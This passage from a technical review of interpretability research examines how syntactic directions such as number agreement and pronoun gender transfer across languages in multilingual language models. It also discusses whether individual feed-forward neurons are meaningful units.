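In every construction, position and model, transfer to other languages was significantly higher than in two controls. One control applied the direction to a different construction, where it should have no effect. The other kept the sentences but replaced *is* and *are* with unrelated words such as *dog* and *give*, to check whether the direction raises the probability of arbitrary words. In a further test of number agreement, the researchers replaced *is* and *are* with *has* and *have*. Transfer between languages remained well above the controls, so the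 direction isn't tied to one verb.

### Similarity, scripts and shared word pieces

Transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax. The table gives the change in the transfer score when the syntactic distance between two languages increases by one standard deviation, across the three positions tested. "Hubs" are languages whose directions work well in other languages and which respond well to directions from other languages. The last two columns show how being a hub in mGPT correlates with similarity to the other languages and with the amount of training text.

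| Construction | Languages | Effect of distance | Hubs and similarity | Hubs and training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | 12 | −0.43 to −0.58 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Pronoun gender | 13 | −0.32 to −0.50 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Filler–gap | 7 | −0.54 to −1.04 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

All the distance effects are significant at the 0.1% level. They are consistent with the correlation between syntactic similarity and shared agreement units in Gemma, but come from a method that doesn't depend on single coordinates. Language family predicted transfer less consistently. For number agreement, transfer within a family was higher than overall transfer at the preposition in all four models, but only in some models at the other two positions. For filler–gap sentences, transfer within a family did not differ significantly from overall transfer.

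Boguraev and colleagues conclude that training text has little effect on transfer. This conclusion fits their results for number agreement and filler–gap sentences, but not for pronoun gender, where the correlation of 0.72 would be significant for 13 languages. They expected smaller models to share more, as the compression explanation predicts, but model size alone had no significant effect. Four models from three families are too few to rule out such an effect.

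Shared word pieces may explain part of the transfer. Boguraev and colleagues measured how similarly the tokenizer splits text in two languages, how many grammatical features the languages share, and how many of their words have a common origin. These measures are correlated, and the study had too few languages to separate their effects. But transfer was also above the controls between languages with different scripts, which share few word pieces. The study included Cyrillic and Persian script for number, and Chinese, Japanese and Korean for pronoun gender. Shared word pieces therefore can't be the only reason that a direction works in another language.

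A direction that works in two languages may also be only part of the mechanism in each. Boguraev and colleagues give the example of Arabic, which has a dual as well as a plural. A number direction from English might transfer less well to Arabic for this reason, but the method would not show how the model represents the dual. Gonen and colleagues' results also illustrate that a strong shared direction can exist alongside many weaker, language-specific ones.

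### The case for individual neurons

The argument about rotating the axes applies more to hidden dimensions than to feed-forward neurons. In principle, one could rotate the axes of the vectors passed between layers and adjust the weights that read and write those vectors. The individual hidden dimensions would change, but the model's outputs would stay almost the same. In practice, the hidden dimensions are not completely arbitrary, as the outlier in XLM-R shows.

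Rotating the axes changes the result for feed-forward neurons, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. For example, if two neurons have values (1, −1), ReLU turns these into (1, 0). On axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same point is (0, 1.41), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the output is still (1, −1) on the original axes. The model's own axes are therefore part of the computation, which makes a single feed-forward neuron more plausible as a meaningful unit.

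Experiments on English agreement support this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* finds that feed-forward neurons describe a model's behaviour with as few units as sparse autoencoder features do, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control subject–verb agreement. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) finds that, in the one-billion-parameter model Pythia, a circuit of 18 feed-forward neurons and one attention head has nearly the same effect on agreement as a set with about 6,000 times as many neurons. Some neurons that act on the verb promote the correct form, while others oppose it.

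So the objection applies most strongly to the overlap counts for grammar, most of which used hidden dimensions. It applies less to the studies of language-specific neurons, but those studies did not cover grammar.

In Gemma 2B, Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that the attention head that carries the subject's number writes it along the same direction in English and Spanish. When they changed Spanish activations along the English direction, the predicted Spanish verb switched between singular and plural. Some of the feed-forward neurons that read this direction act only in Spanish, so languages can share a direction without sharing all the neurons that read it.
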